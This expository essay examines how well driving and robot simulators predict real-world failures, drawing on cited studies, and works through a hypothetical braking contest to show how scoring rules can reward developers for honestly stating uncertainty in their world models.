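In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) ran the same driver-assistance tests in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The system warns the driver about pedestrians in the car's path but does not brake. The team kept the scene as simple as they could, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. They varied only five numbers: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates.

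A search program looked for dangerous combinations in two simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and produced 400 scenarios from each. The system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios (57%) and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios (59%). These totals are similar, but they are not enough to show that the simulators agreed.

The team then ran every scenario in the other simulator. Of the 236 failures found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) also occurred in PreScan, but only 78 of the 229 found in PreScan (34%) also occurred in Pro-SiVIC. In 45 of the other 151 cases, the system detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC. In the remaining 106, the car and the pedestrian never came dangerously close there, although both simulators had received the same speeds and starting positions.

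An engineer would also draw different lessons from the two simulators. In PreScan, most failures happened when the car was going faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed separated most failures from successes. The only clear warning common to both was that the system did badly above 72 km/h.

Some disagreement between the simulators was likely because the team chose scenarios by using a program to search one simulator for failures. Such a search tends to find some failures that depend on that simulator's quirks and don't occur in others. The simulators also modeled pedestrians and sensors differently, and about a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages to the warning system were lost, so the team repeated each scenario 20 times to compensate for the losses. The team did not test a real car, so it could not determine which simulator was more accurate.

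Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and measuring outcomes that depend little on their sensor models. The shortest distance between the pedestrian and the warning zone usually agreed to within a metre between simulators, but the estimated time to collision, which came from the simulated sensor, differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of the scenarios from Pro-SiVIC and 30% of those from PreScan. Following this advice helps make results consistent, but a contest that measured only such outcomes could miss sensor faults like the reflections that made the racing car crash.

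### Counting only shared failures

One way to reduce false alarms is to count a failure only if it happens in two simulators. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tried this with neural networks that keep a car in its lane. They generated winding roads, ran each one in the simulators BeamNG and Udacity, and multiplied the two failure rates for each type of road. A type that always caused failures in one simulator and never in the other therefore scored zero.

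In four of six cases, the combined rate correlated better with failures in a third simulator, Donkey, than either the BeamNG or the Udacity rate did alone. For one network, the correlation was 0.71, against 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. Donkey models a small physical car, and it served as a substitute for the real one because earlier work had found similar steering angles in both. But similar steering on average does not guarantee that the simulated and real cars crash on the same roads.

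In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran every road in two simulators during the search itself and favoured roads that caused failures in both. They then ran a sample of these roads five times each in a third simulator. On average, 70% of the failures recurred in all five runs, compared with 65% for the earlier method and 47% for a search in one simulator.

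The 47% is not directly comparable, because failures found in a single simulator had to recur in both of the others, while the rest had to recur in only one. If the two checks were independent, a 69% chance of passing each would give about a 47% chance of passing both. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from this difference in the number of checks.

The results also depended heavily on which network was driving. Failures common to BeamNG and Donkey recurred in Udacity 98% or 99% of the time for two networks, but only 26% of the time for the third. The high figures may partly reflect a weakness in Udacity, whose car could not steer as sharply as those in the other two simulators. A simulator in which every car crashed would reproduce every failure. To judge whether a simulator is reliable, a scorer therefore has to check that safe runs recur in it as well as failures.

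Counting only the failures that two simulators share can be the wrong rule for finding errors in a world model. If only one simulator includes the warehouse cart's brake delay, the cart will crash only in that one, and the rule would discard the crash as a false alarm. Disagreements are worth looking for instead. Sorokin and colleagues reversed their search to find roads on which the simulators disagreed, then used those roads to train a program that predicts disagreements. A scorer could use a similar search to choose physical tests.

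### Choosing track tests from simulation

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used simulation to choose tests for a full-size car running the Apollo driving software. The car had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and went on. The scenario, which the team wrote in a formal language, had three variables: when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The team also built a detailed copy of a Californian test track in the LGSVL simulator.

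A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. The team chose seven cases to repeat on the track with a pedestrian dummy. Two were unsafe in simulation. Three were safe but had unsafe neighbours, meaning that slightly different values caused failures. The other two were safe and had only safe neighbours.

| Simulated result | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
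|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Safe, unsafe neighbours | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Safe, unsafe neighbours | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Safe, unsafe neighbours | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe, safe neighbours | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe, safe neighbours | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

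When cases that were unsafe in simulation were run on the track, five of the eight runs were also unsafe (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. For cases that were safe in simulation, 14 of the 15 runs were also safe (93.3%). The exception was a near miss in a case with one of the largest simulated distances, so the unsafe cases neighbouring it were a better sign of the risk than that distance.

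These results show that simulation can make track testing much more productive. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to do about 25 runs, so picking cases at random would probably have found few failures or none.

Even with the 93.3% result, most failures on the track could come from cases that looked safe in simulation. If the measured rates applied to all 1,294 cases, then of every 1,000 runs, 20 would be of unsafe cases and cause about 12 failures, while 980 would be of safe cases and cause about 65. The safe cases would then account for more than four-fifths of the failures. The true share could be much lower, because ten of the 15 safe runs were of cases with unsafe neighbours. The other five are too few to give a useful estimate.

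Identical tests also had very different results on the track, partly because the team had to start the dummy by hand. If a case is unsafe in 62.5% of its real runs, even a simulator with exactly the same failure rate would match a single track run only about 53% of the time (0.625² + 0.375²). A scorer should therefore repeat each case both in simulation and on the track, and compare the failure rates.

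Fremont and colleagues also fed the timings measured on the track back into the simulator and compared the paths of the simulated and real cars. The largest differences were between 5 and 11, on a scale that combines metres and seconds. With an error of 5 m, a simulation could prove the real car safe only if the simulated car stayed at least 7.5 m from the pedestrian, which it did not do in any of the seven cases. The team concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

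### Errors shared with the world model

A scoring simulator misses any error it shares with the world model, like the wrong data sheet in the cart example. Suppose two teams each have a 10% chance of leaving out brake delay. If they work independently, both will leave it out 1% of the time. But if half of that 10% comes from a textbook that both teams follow, both will leave it out at least 5% of the time. Adding more simulators based on the same textbook cannot bring the figure below 5%.

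Simulators can share errors through common code. Biagiola and colleagues report that Udacity uses Nvidia's PhysX physics engine, and Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, report the same of Donkey. A fault in that engine could affect both. But in five of Biagiola and colleagues' six comparisons, BeamNG's failure rates correlated better with Donkey's than Udacity's did, so a shared engine does not make two simulators behave alike.

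Errors can also go unnoticed when the simulator and the system being tested share data. Fremont and colleagues used one survey of the track to build both the simulated world and the detailed maps the real car used. If the survey had misplaced a lane marking, the car's map would still have matched the simulated road, and the error could have shown up only on the track. Similarly, the lane-keeping networks in Sorokin and colleagues' study had trained on images from all three simulators, so the third simulator was not new to them even though the search had not used it.

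Common simplifications are the hardest to notice because separate teams can make them independently. Kadian and colleagues found that several other simulators and game engines also let objects slide along walls, which makes movement smoother for human players. Testing the navigation models in one of those would probably have produced the same false results.

To look for errors that the world model and the simulator share, a scorer can list every quantity and mechanism the safety proof depends on and record its source in each. Where both use the same source, someone should measure the real machine. Some physical runs are still necessary to catch what the list leaves out.

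### Validation for the intended use

Evidence that a simulator is accurate for one purpose may be of little use in judging its accuracy for another. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) makes this argument about simulators learned from data. An error in such a simulator can spread to every system trained in it and every certificate based on it. The article therefore argues that whoever deploys a system must first show that the simulator is valid for its intended use. This duty would apply when the system moves physical equipment, informs a safety decision or supports a certification, whatever type of model it uses. The article also asks whether anyone has independently tested that results carry over to reality.

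This also applies to simulators that people write by hand. To rank entrants, a scorer needs evidence that the ranking holds on real machines, such as a high correlation between simulated and real results on the same task. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates for robots picking up objects. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials. To find errors in a world model, the scorer needs to know how often simulated crashes recur on the real machine, which Fremont and colleagues measured. A claim that a controller fails in at most 1% of runs needs the most evidence, because the simulator must match the real failure rate and conditions must occur in it as often as they do in real use.

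Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies and found that 94% reported some measurement or validation. But only 61 (26%) measured more than one of four things: the sensors' accuracy, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's motion and the safety outcome. A study that shows only that simulated camera images look realistic doesn't establish whether the car will crash in the same places in simulation as on the road.

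Scorers can collect some of the missing evidence without risking real collisions. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco drove a small physical car while adding virtual obstacles to the readings from its camera and depth sensor. They found that this mixed method reproduced real behaviour better than pure simulation did, and that errors in the simulated sensors mattered more than errors in the car's motion. The method is limited because a virtual obstacle will not reflect a real laser beam. They also ran the driving software on the same workstation in every test, which kept the comparison fair but would hide timing errors like the one that slowed the drones.

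### How repeated scoring reveals the hidden dynamics

A simulator can be accurate and independent of the world model at first, but lose its value as a test once entrants have used it many times. Suppose the hidden simulator gives the warehouse cart a fixed braking rate between 2.5 and 5, so the cart needs between 1.6 and 3.2 m to stop from full speed. The developer submits a cart that starts braking 2.4 m from the wall. If it crashes, the stopping distance is more than 2.4 m, and if it passes, the distance is less. Each further submission can halve the remaining range, so ten pass-or-fail results give the stopping distance to within 2 mm. Under the air hockey contest's limit of one run a day, this search would take ten days.

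If the score includes the cart's final distance from the wall, a single submission is enough to find the braking rate. A cart that starts braking at 2.87 m and stops 0.37 m from the wall took 2.5 m to stop, so the braking rate must be 3.2. Drawing a new rate for each episode prevents this, but the share of crashes at different braking distances still reveals the range of rates and how likely each part of that range is.

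The same approach works for mechanisms as well as numbers. Kadian and colleagues compared the robot's scores with scores from 22 versions of Habitat, and the version that matched best had no sliding. A contestant without access to the hidden simulator's code or recordings could run a few controllers in many versions of a public simulator and look for the version whose results match the official scores.

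Repeated scoring also allows the accidental overfitting that the 2015 paper on holdout reuse describes. Suppose the scorer reuses the same n hidden episodes for every submission, and a controller passes if it never fails. For a single controller, 300 episodes would be enough to rule out a failure rate above 1%, as with the cart's stops. But if the developer chooses each new controller after seeing earlier results, 20 submissions could involve any of about a million different controllers (2²⁰), depending on the results along the way. To keep the chance that any bad one passes below 5%, the scorer needs

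2²⁰ × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which takes about 1,680 episodes. If the scorer also reports the failure rate to the nearest 0.1%, there are about 1,000 possible results each time, and the number of episodes rises to about 13,400. These are worst-case figures, and most developers would make less use of the results. The 2015 paper's algorithm can reduce the number by limiting what each answer reveals.

Running more episodes protects only against controllers that score well by chance on a small sample. But each score then reveals more about the simulator's dynamics. Once developers build these dynamics into their world models, the simulator is no longer held out, as happened with Gazebo.

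Scorers can slow the leak by limiting submissions and reporting only whether each one passed. A separate simulator for the final score is safer if it has different mechanisms as well as different parameter values, and scores each entrant only once. The organizers would have to validate this simulator against the real machine without publishing the measurements, which would describe the machine's dynamics. An outside reviewer could check the measurements in confidence before the contest. The organizers could publish them afterwards, but would then need a new simulator for the next contest.

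## A worked contest: can the score reward an honest world model?

Suppose a contest's organizers have an accurate scoring simulator and no entrant has worked out its hidden dynamics. The organizers still have to decide how to turn runs into points, and that decision determines whether a developer gains or loses by admitting uncertainty. The contest below is hypothetical and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

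In each episode, a gatekeeper reads the gap between a car and an obstacle. It either keeps the car parked or lets it drive at 20 m/s. A car that drives enters the gap at full speed and brakes at once. If its deceleration is a m/s², it needs

20²/(2a) = 200/a metres

to stop. The gatekeeper lets it drive only if the gap is at least the longest stopping distance in its world model.

The gaps are 30, 35, 45, 60 and 100 m, and the hidden decelerations are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 m/s². The organizers run every combination once, which makes 25 episodes.

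Entrant A's world model has a deceleration of exactly 8, so its gatekeeper permits gaps of 25 m or more. Entrant B declares a range of 5 to 9 and permits gaps of 40 m or more. Entrant C declares 1 to 9 and permits gaps of 200 m or more. All three have correct proofs.

| Entrant | Declared deceleration | Safe drives if it is always 8 | Safe drives with hidden values | Crashes with hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
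| A | 8 | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| B | 5 to 9 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| C | 1 to 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the deceleration is always 8, caution only lowers the score. B refuses ten drives that would have been safe, and C refuses all 25. With the hidden values, A crashes at a gap of 30 m when the deceleration is 5 or 6, and at 35 m when it is 5. In the worst crash, A hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

### How large the crash penalty has to be

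If each safe drive earns one point and each crash loses k points, A scores 22 − 3k and B scores 15, so B wins only if k is more than 7/3. C overtakes A once k is more than 22/3, but it never overtakes B.

A and B differ only in the ten episodes with gaps of 30 or 35 m, where A drives and B stays parked. A stops safely in seven of them and crashes in three. With a penalty of k, driving is worthwhile if the chance of a safe stop is above k/(k + 1), which is 70% when k is 7/3.

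Contests for verification software use much larger penalties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and scores zero if it gives no answer. Beyer's *Software Verification and Witness Validation* (2024) describes a scale that gives 2 points for correctly reporting that a program satisfies a property and takes away 32 for reporting this wrongly. SV-COMP, the software contest that uses this scale, kept it for 2026. In both contests, a tool should call something safe only if it is at least about 94% likely to be right. If the braking contest used the neural-network contest's 15-to-1 ratio of penalty to reward, A would score −23, which is worse than never driving.

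Those penalties apply to errors in the verifier, and A's verifier made none. But the neural-network contest has a rule that would also suit tests of world models. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it, and the organizers check by running the network on that input. A recorded crash in a scoring simulator is the same kind of evidence, because anyone can replay it.

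The threshold of 7/3 depends on how often the hidden values are dangerous. Suppose decelerations of 5 and 6 each occur in only 1% of episodes. A would then crash in 0.6% of episodes and make an extra safe drive in 39.4%, so B would have the higher expected score only if k were above about 66. If a crash did no more harm than 20 missed drives, A's rule would be better on such roads. The organizers should therefore base k on the harm a crash does, not on which entrant they want to win, and for a real car k would then be very large.

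### Prizes and pass marks

Even an enormous penalty can fail if only the winner gets anything. Suppose the organizers draw one of the five decelerations at random and use it for the whole contest. If they draw 7, 8 or 9, A makes five safe drives and B makes three, so A wins at least 60% of such contests, however large k is. When A crashes and finishes last, it gets nothing whether the crash was mild or terrible.

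*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem for probability forecasts. Suppose one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance, a rival thinks 90%, and the prize goes to whoever has the better score. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. By claiming 95% instead, the first forecaster would win whenever the event happens, which raises their estimated chance of winning to 80%. This occurs in practice. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict basketball results said that he had modelled the other entries as well as the games, then looked for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

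Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for choosing a single winner can make honesty every forecaster's uniquely best strategy. They instead use a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of the prize. With many independent events, they hold one lottery for each and award the prize to the forecaster who wins the most. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Engineers might dislike having a lottery decide a contest. A contest for controllers can reduce the problem more simply by drawing new values for every episode, running many episodes and publishing each entrant's total.

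With a pass mark, entrants don't have to compete with each other, but there can be a loophole. Suppose an entrant passes if it crashes in fewer than 10% of episodes and drives safely in more than half. A fails because it crashes in 12% of episodes, and C fails because it never drives. But a program that randomly uses A's rule in 80% of episodes and C's in the other 20% would on average crash in 9.6% and drive safely in 70.4%, so it would pass even though nobody has improved either world model.

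*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows when a regulator can prevent this. In its model, companies pay a fee to enter a market, choose a licence, and earn an amount that depends on how their product performs in tests. The regulator wants entry to be profitable only for companies that meet the requirement. The paper proves that this is possible if and only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. Convexity means that every random mixture of failing products also fails. A checklist often breaks this condition, as the two-part pass mark does. A single points total satisfies it, because a mixture of A and C has an expected total between those of A and C.

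The theorem assumes that companies know how their products will perform. A developer who knows the brakes are unreliable would stay out of such a market, but one who sincerely believes that the deceleration is always 8 would pay the fee and enter. The licences therefore deter only bluffing, while a wrong world model is more often an honest mistake.

### Separating honest uncertainty from tuned pessimism

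A fourth entrant, D, has a world model with a deceleration of exactly 5. Its gatekeeper permits gaps of 40 m or more, as B's does. D's developer may have lowered the deceleration until the crashes stopped, or may have measured only one wet road. B and D make the same decision in every episode, so they get the same score whatever the crash penalty or hidden values.

For this task alone, there is no need to separate them, since the two cars are equally safe. The difference matters when someone uses the world model for another purpose, because a braking figure that is pessimistic for stopping behind an obstacle is optimistic for a car following behind. Suppose a second car follows at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². Under D's model, both cars need 40 m to stop, so the second car could follow with almost no gap. If the leading car actually brakes at 9 m/s², it stops in 22 m, and the second car needs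 a gap of about 18 m to avoid hitting it.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give a medical example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. A deliberately cautious estimate of the test's false-positive rate, 3 in 13,000, put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8%. A candid estimate of 1 in 14,000, based on everything the family had learned about the test, put it at 5.3%. Caution about the test made the disorder look less likely. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should report what they know about each input and be cautious when making the decision instead.

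To reward B for doing so, the organizers have to score the stated range as well as the driving. The standard method is the interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2007) discuss in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*. For a stated range from l to u and an actual value x, the penalty is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from x to the range),

where the distance is zero if x lies inside the range. The organizers choose α, which is the share of values that the range may miss. If α is 10%, every unit of distance costs as much as 20 units of width.

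| Entrant | Stated range | Average penalty, hidden values 5 to 9 | Penalty if the value is always 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 28 | 0 |
| B | 5 to 9 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 to 9 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 40 | 60 |

B now beats D by a wide margin. It also beats C, whose range is wider than necessary. If the brakes always give 8 m/s², A scores best, as it should, because its precise statement is then correct.

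The score encourages honesty. If a developer raises the lower end of a range slightly, the range gets a little narrower in every episode, but the score adds a penalty 20 times as large as that reduction whenever the value falls below the new end. The change therefore helps the developer only if the chance of such a value is under 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the upper end, so the best range leaves 5% of the developer's probability below it and 5% above it, which is what the organizers asked for when they set α to 10%.

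Counting how often ranges contain the true value is a poor substitute for the score. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a process whose uncertainty changes from step to step, and compared methods of giving 95% ranges for its next value. In 100,000 forecasts, the correct ranges had an average width of 4.00 and contained the value 95.01% of the time. A rival method's ranges had an average width of 3.79 and contained it 94.98% of the time. These figures favor the rival, but its average penalty was 10.64, against 9.55 for the correct ranges. It reduced the average width by giving very narrow ranges exactly when the process was most uncertain. A braking model could do the same by giving narrow ranges on wet roads and wide ones on dry roads.

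The interval score is less suitable for rare dangers. With α at 10%, a developer who thinks that 3% of roads are icy does best by leaving ice out of the range. The organizers would need an α below 0.2% to reward developers for including a condition with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each unit of distance outside the range would then carry a larger penalty than 1,000 units of width, so one miss could outweigh everything else in the score.

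The organizers could also score only the lower end of the range, since strong brakes never cause a crash into the obstacle. But B and D have the same lower end, so such a score could not separate them.

### Combining the two scores

Suppose the organizers subtract w times the average interval penalty from each entrant's driving score. B then beats D by 36w points, so any positive weight separates them. B beats A if 3k + 24w is more than 7. If w is 0.3, B would beat A even without a crash penalty.

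The organizers also have to stop entrants from stating a range other than the one their controller relies on. Otherwise, A could keep its gatekeeper and copy B's range. Requiring a proof for the stated range prevents this, because a car with a deceleration of 5 cannot stop in 30 m, so no valid proof can show that it does. D, however, could restate its range as 5 to 9 without changing its program, and the proof would still hold. If D's developer had known that the brakes vary, the score would have led them to disclose it.

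Adding the scores together weakens the incentive for honesty that the interval score provides on its own, because the declared range now also determines how often the car may drive. With k = 2 and w = 0.3, a developer who knows all five hidden values earns 15 − 0.3 × 4 = 13.8 points by declaring 5 to 9. Declaring 6 to 9 would let the car drive at 35 m, which adds four safe drives and one crash. The interval penalty rises to 7, but the total is 19 − 2 − 0.3 × 7 = 14.9. The developer therefore scores higher by leaving out a value that occurs in a fifth of episodes. In this example, declaring the full range scores higher only when k is above about 3.1.

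### Ranges without probabilities

The argument for the interval score assumes that the developer can say how likely each deceleration is. Developers build many conservative world models because they cannot estimate these probabilities. Suppose a developer believes only that the chance of ice is somewhere between 1% and 10%. With α at 10%, the developer should leave ice out if its chance is 1% and include it if its chance is 10%. The score does not determine which to choose when the developer knows only the range.

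No scoring formula solves this completely. A score is strictly proper if an honest report has a better expected score than any other. The Brier score is strictly proper for single probabilities. But Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, found no such score for forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability, and they published a fuller impossibility result in 2012. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, generalize that result slightly and use it to argue against holding both that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that a set of probabilities can represent a rational belief.

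In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) consider a forecaster who might think the chance of rain is between 60% and 80%. To prefer an honest report, the forecaster must expect it to score at least as well as any other report under every probability in that range. They prove that only a score that is the same for every report can guarantee this, and such a score gives no reason to be honest.

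They then let the user of the forecast announce how it will turn the range into a decision. This resolves the forecaster's indecision but brings back the problem of D. If the user will plan for the worst case, a developer can report only the worst case, because reporting "exactly 5" leads to the same decisions and the same payment as "5 to 9". *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) studies users who plan this way. For ordinary probabilities, scoring well goes together with calibration, which means that events happen as often as the forecasts predict, but for ranges a forecaster can achieve one without the other.

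Singh and colleagues get an honest range by having the user draw the decision rule at random after receiving the report. In a braking contest, the organizers might collect the ranges and then draw weights for their two ends. If the weights were equal, they would treat the ends of B's range, decelerations of 5 and 9, as equally likely, choose the best speed on that assumption, and score B on the result. D's report would lead to the same speed whatever the weights, so its developer would lose the benefit of faster driving when the weights favour strong brakes. Singh and colleagues prove that if every weighting has a chance of being drawn, reporting honestly is the only best strategy.

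Two conditions make this hard to use in a contest. First, the decision must be fine enough that different beliefs lead to different choices, so the gatekeeper would have to choose a speed instead of just allowing or refusing a drive. Second, the proof assumes that developers judge their own prospects using the weights that the organizers draw. A developer who has no idea how likely ice is might accept those weights, but one who wants to win has no reason to. The result shows that the impossibility depends on fixing the rule in advance, but testing whether developers respond as the theory predicts would require an experiment with controllers.

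### Crashes inside and outside the declared range

Suppose the organizers add five more episodes with a hidden deceleration of 4 m/s². The car now needs 50 m to stop. B still permits the drive at 45 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

| Entrant | Safe drives in 30 episodes | Crashes | Score if k is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 6 | −66 |
| B | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This crash shows that B's declared range was too narrow for the simulator's roads. It does not contradict the proof, because it happened outside that range. B's developer can fix this by declaring 4 to 9, which raises the minimum gap to 50 m and reduces the number of safe drives from 17 to 12.

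A crash inside the range would be more serious. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act, but B's world model has no delay. At a deceleration of 5, the car rolls 6 m before it begins to slow and then needs another 40 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at a gap of 45 m. B had guaranteed a safe stop at any deceleration from 5 to 9, so one such crash refutes the guarantee, just as a failure at a declared mass would have in the drone's range test. Widening the range of decelerations would hide the problem at this gap without correcting the model. The developer has to find the missing delay, and until then nobody should rely on the model's other guarantees.

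A developer might object that leaving delay out of the world model amounts to declaring a delay of zero, so this crash was also outside the declared range. If the organizers accepted that argument, they could never refute a guarantee, because every crash involves some departure from the model. They should ask for ranges of quantities they can measure, and require the guarantee to hold despite anything the developer left out.

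People can reasonably disagree about whether a crash outside the declared range should lower the score. Those against counting it can argue that the developer said where the guarantee ends. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a world model should state its domain of applicability because its assumptions may hold only some of the time. Engineers do not consider a bridge faulty because it collapses under ten times its posted load. If these crashes count, organizers can also make any entrant that drives fail by testing a harsh enough value. At a deceleration of 1, the car needs 200 m to stop, so every entrant that drives at any of the five gaps crashes. Developers who expect such tests will declare ranges like C's. Even when 4 is the only added value, C, whose car never moves, wins the contest if k is more than 17.

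But a narrow range does not protect the people in the car. Dalrymple and colleagues also require a world model to cover all potential effects that matter for safety, and to overestimate them where feasible. A developer who has left out a common kind of road has not met that standard, even if the stated range makes the omission clear. Ignoring failures outside the range also has a decisive practical flaw. All of A's crashes are at decelerations other than 8, so none of them would count, and A would keep its 22 points in the original contest and beat B at any value of k.

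The disagreement can partly be settled by asking whether anyone could have known in time that the car was outside its range. A driver can read a bridge's weight limit before crossing. B's range would work like that limit if the car could measure the road's grip and refuse to drive when the deceleration would be below 5. In this contest, the gatekeeper receives only the gap, so it can't tell when the car is outside the range. Crashes outside the range should therefore carry the same k-point penalty as any others, as long as the organizers announce the kinds of road in advance and use only hidden values that occur on them. A crash inside the range should carry a larger penalty, because it also invalidates the certificate.

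### How little a clean record proves

B had no crashes in its 15 original drives, but that is weak evidence that it will rarely crash. Suppose that a controller crashes with probability p in each of n independent runs. The chance that it never crashes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, the bound is

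p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule behind the warehouse cart's 300 stops. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, as a reminder that a complication may be possible even if they have never seen it. For 15 runs without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 20%, and the exact bound is 18%. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, a scorer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in n runs raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

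Here n is the number of drives, not the number of episodes. C also has no crashes, but it has never driven, so its record is no evidence of how safely it would drive.

The rule applies only to runs drawn independently from the conditions of interest. The 25 episodes in the contest are a fixed grid, so B's record shows that 15 particular combinations are safe but can't be used to estimate a crash rate. A large random test can also contain very few dangerous episodes. If only 1% of 3,000 drives have a deceleration of 5, that is 30 drives, and even if none of them crashes, the scorer can rule out only crash rates above about 10% at that deceleration.

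This limit affects the incentives as well as the evidence. On the roads where decelerations of 5 and 6 each occur 1% of the time, A crashes in 0.6% of episodes. In a contest of 25 random episodes, A has an 86% chance of never crashing, in which case it would almost certainly beat B whatever the penalty. The organizers would need about 500 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of A's crashes. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the software contest used 36,402 tasks for C alone, which gives rare errors many chances to appear. However, its tasks are public, and teams can fix their tools after seeing trial results. Both practices would reveal the hidden dynamics in a contest like this one.

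Simulated episodes are easy to run in large numbers, but the same arithmetic makes physical tests impractical for very rare failures. About one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on research by the RAND Corporation. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need over 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

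The 3/n bound uses only the runs. Winkler and colleagues show how much other knowledge can change the bound. After 167 patients had received a new X-ray contrast agent without a serious reaction, the rule gave an upper bound of 1.8%. An older agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. An analysis that began by assuming the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one gave a bound of 0.11%.

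A proof justifies a similar reduction only for failures that the world model describes, not for those caused by errors in the model. To judge how likely such errors are, a scorer could use the team's record with earlier world models, if that record is long. Otherwise, 3/n is the safer figure to report.

### Whether such a contest rewards honesty

The best argument that the score can reward an honest world model is that a developer who doesn't know the hidden values can still gain by admitting doubt. Suppose a developer thinks the deceleration is equally likely to be always 8 or to vary uniformly from 5 to 9. Submitting A's gatekeeper has an expected score of 23.5 − 1.5k, while submitting B's always earns 15, so B's is better when k is more than about 5.7. In a contest scored in the developer's own world model, A's would always win. Scoring the stated range adds a reason to describe the doubt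 accurately, since A's false precision and C's excess width both lose points.

The main objection is that organizers observe only drives and statements, not what developers believe. A developer who never measured a brake could guess how much organizers usually vary parameters, declare 5 to 9, and earn the same score as B. An honest developer can also lose. If the hidden values had been only 7, 8 and 9, A would have made 15 safe drives to B's nine and won at every k, even though B might have been right about real roads, where a deceleration of 5 does occur. A's developer may have sincerely believed its statement after carefully measuring dry roads, and the contest would penalize that honest mistake as heavily as a bluff.

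The second argument is correct about what the score measures. The score rewards developers whose ranges match the scoring simulator, whether they chose those ranges through evidence, luck or studying the organizers. It also penalizes sincere mistakes, but this is not a defect, because a mistake puts the people in front of the car in the same danger whether or not it is sincere.

The organizers can make guessing about their choices no more useful than learning about brakes. They could measure the decelerations of many real cars on many real roads, draw the hidden values from those measurements, and announce this procedure in advance without publishing the data. A developer's best forecast of the simulator would then also be the best forecast of the road, and the surest way to improve it would be to measure real brakes.
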